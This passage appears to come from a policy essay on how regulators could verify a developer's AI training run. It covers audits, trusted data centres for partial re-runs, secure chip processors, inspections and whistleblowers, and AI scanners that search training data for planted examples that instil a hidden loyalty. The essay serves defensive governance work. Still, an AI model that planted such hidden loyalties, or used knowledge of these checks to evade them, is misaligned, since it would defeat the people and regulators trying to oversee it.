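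SB 813 gives developers some reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. But a developer that wanted this evidence could ask for a review that covers its risk procedures and leaves out its training data. The laws may still help by creating a supply of qualified auditors for a future rule that requires deeper access.

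A regulator with legal powers would be in a stronger position than an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays. The EU's AI Office has such powers, although its routine checks don't extend to individual training examples. In the United States, Pistillo and colleagues propose that a federal centre called CAISSI set a common standard for reporting how much work, review and decision-making companies have handed to AI agents. Companies now disclose this voluntarily and measure it in different ways. A regulator could learn from such reports whether any human had reviewed the training data, but would still need access to the data to check it.

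### A data centre that both sides trust

A regulator that wants to re-run parts of Larkfield's training needs a place to do it. Larkfield would worry that the regulator might leak its weights, and the regulator would worry that Larkfield's own computers might give false results. A jointly trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart considered for rival countries, would address both worries.

The data centre for a domestic check wouldn't have to be enormous. Repeating 1% of a training run at California's threshold would take about 700,000 GPU-hours. If the software gave identical results on a smaller group of chips, 1,000 GPUs could finish in 29 days for about $2.1 million. Larkfield and the regulator could jointly inspect the machines, disconnect them from outside networks and guard the building.

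They could also limit what leaves the building. If the regulator receives only a pass or fail for each of 1,000 re-runs, the results can carry at most 1,000 bits, whereas the weights of a model with a trillion 16-bit numbers take up 16 trillion. Joint guards would still need to stop anyone from carrying out a drive, and a failed check would probably lead the regulator to demand more detail.

Another option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip in the developer's own data centre. The processor could save parts of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared training run, inside a case that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing, but warned that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research.

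In the meantime, inspectors could visit the data centre, count the chips, install cameras and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, because people can reveal many kinds of violation and governments already have experience with both. If a loyalty was trained in through the declared data, an employee who knows why somebody added a file might be more useful than any number of re-runs. This works only if an employee knows, which becomes less likely as AI agents do more of the work.

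The training data could also be read at the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a model and report only its conclusions. The same system could search the training data for planted examples. Both sides would first have to agree on whose system to use. Alternatively, each side could bring its own and run both on the same data, with a joint panel reading whatever either system flagged.
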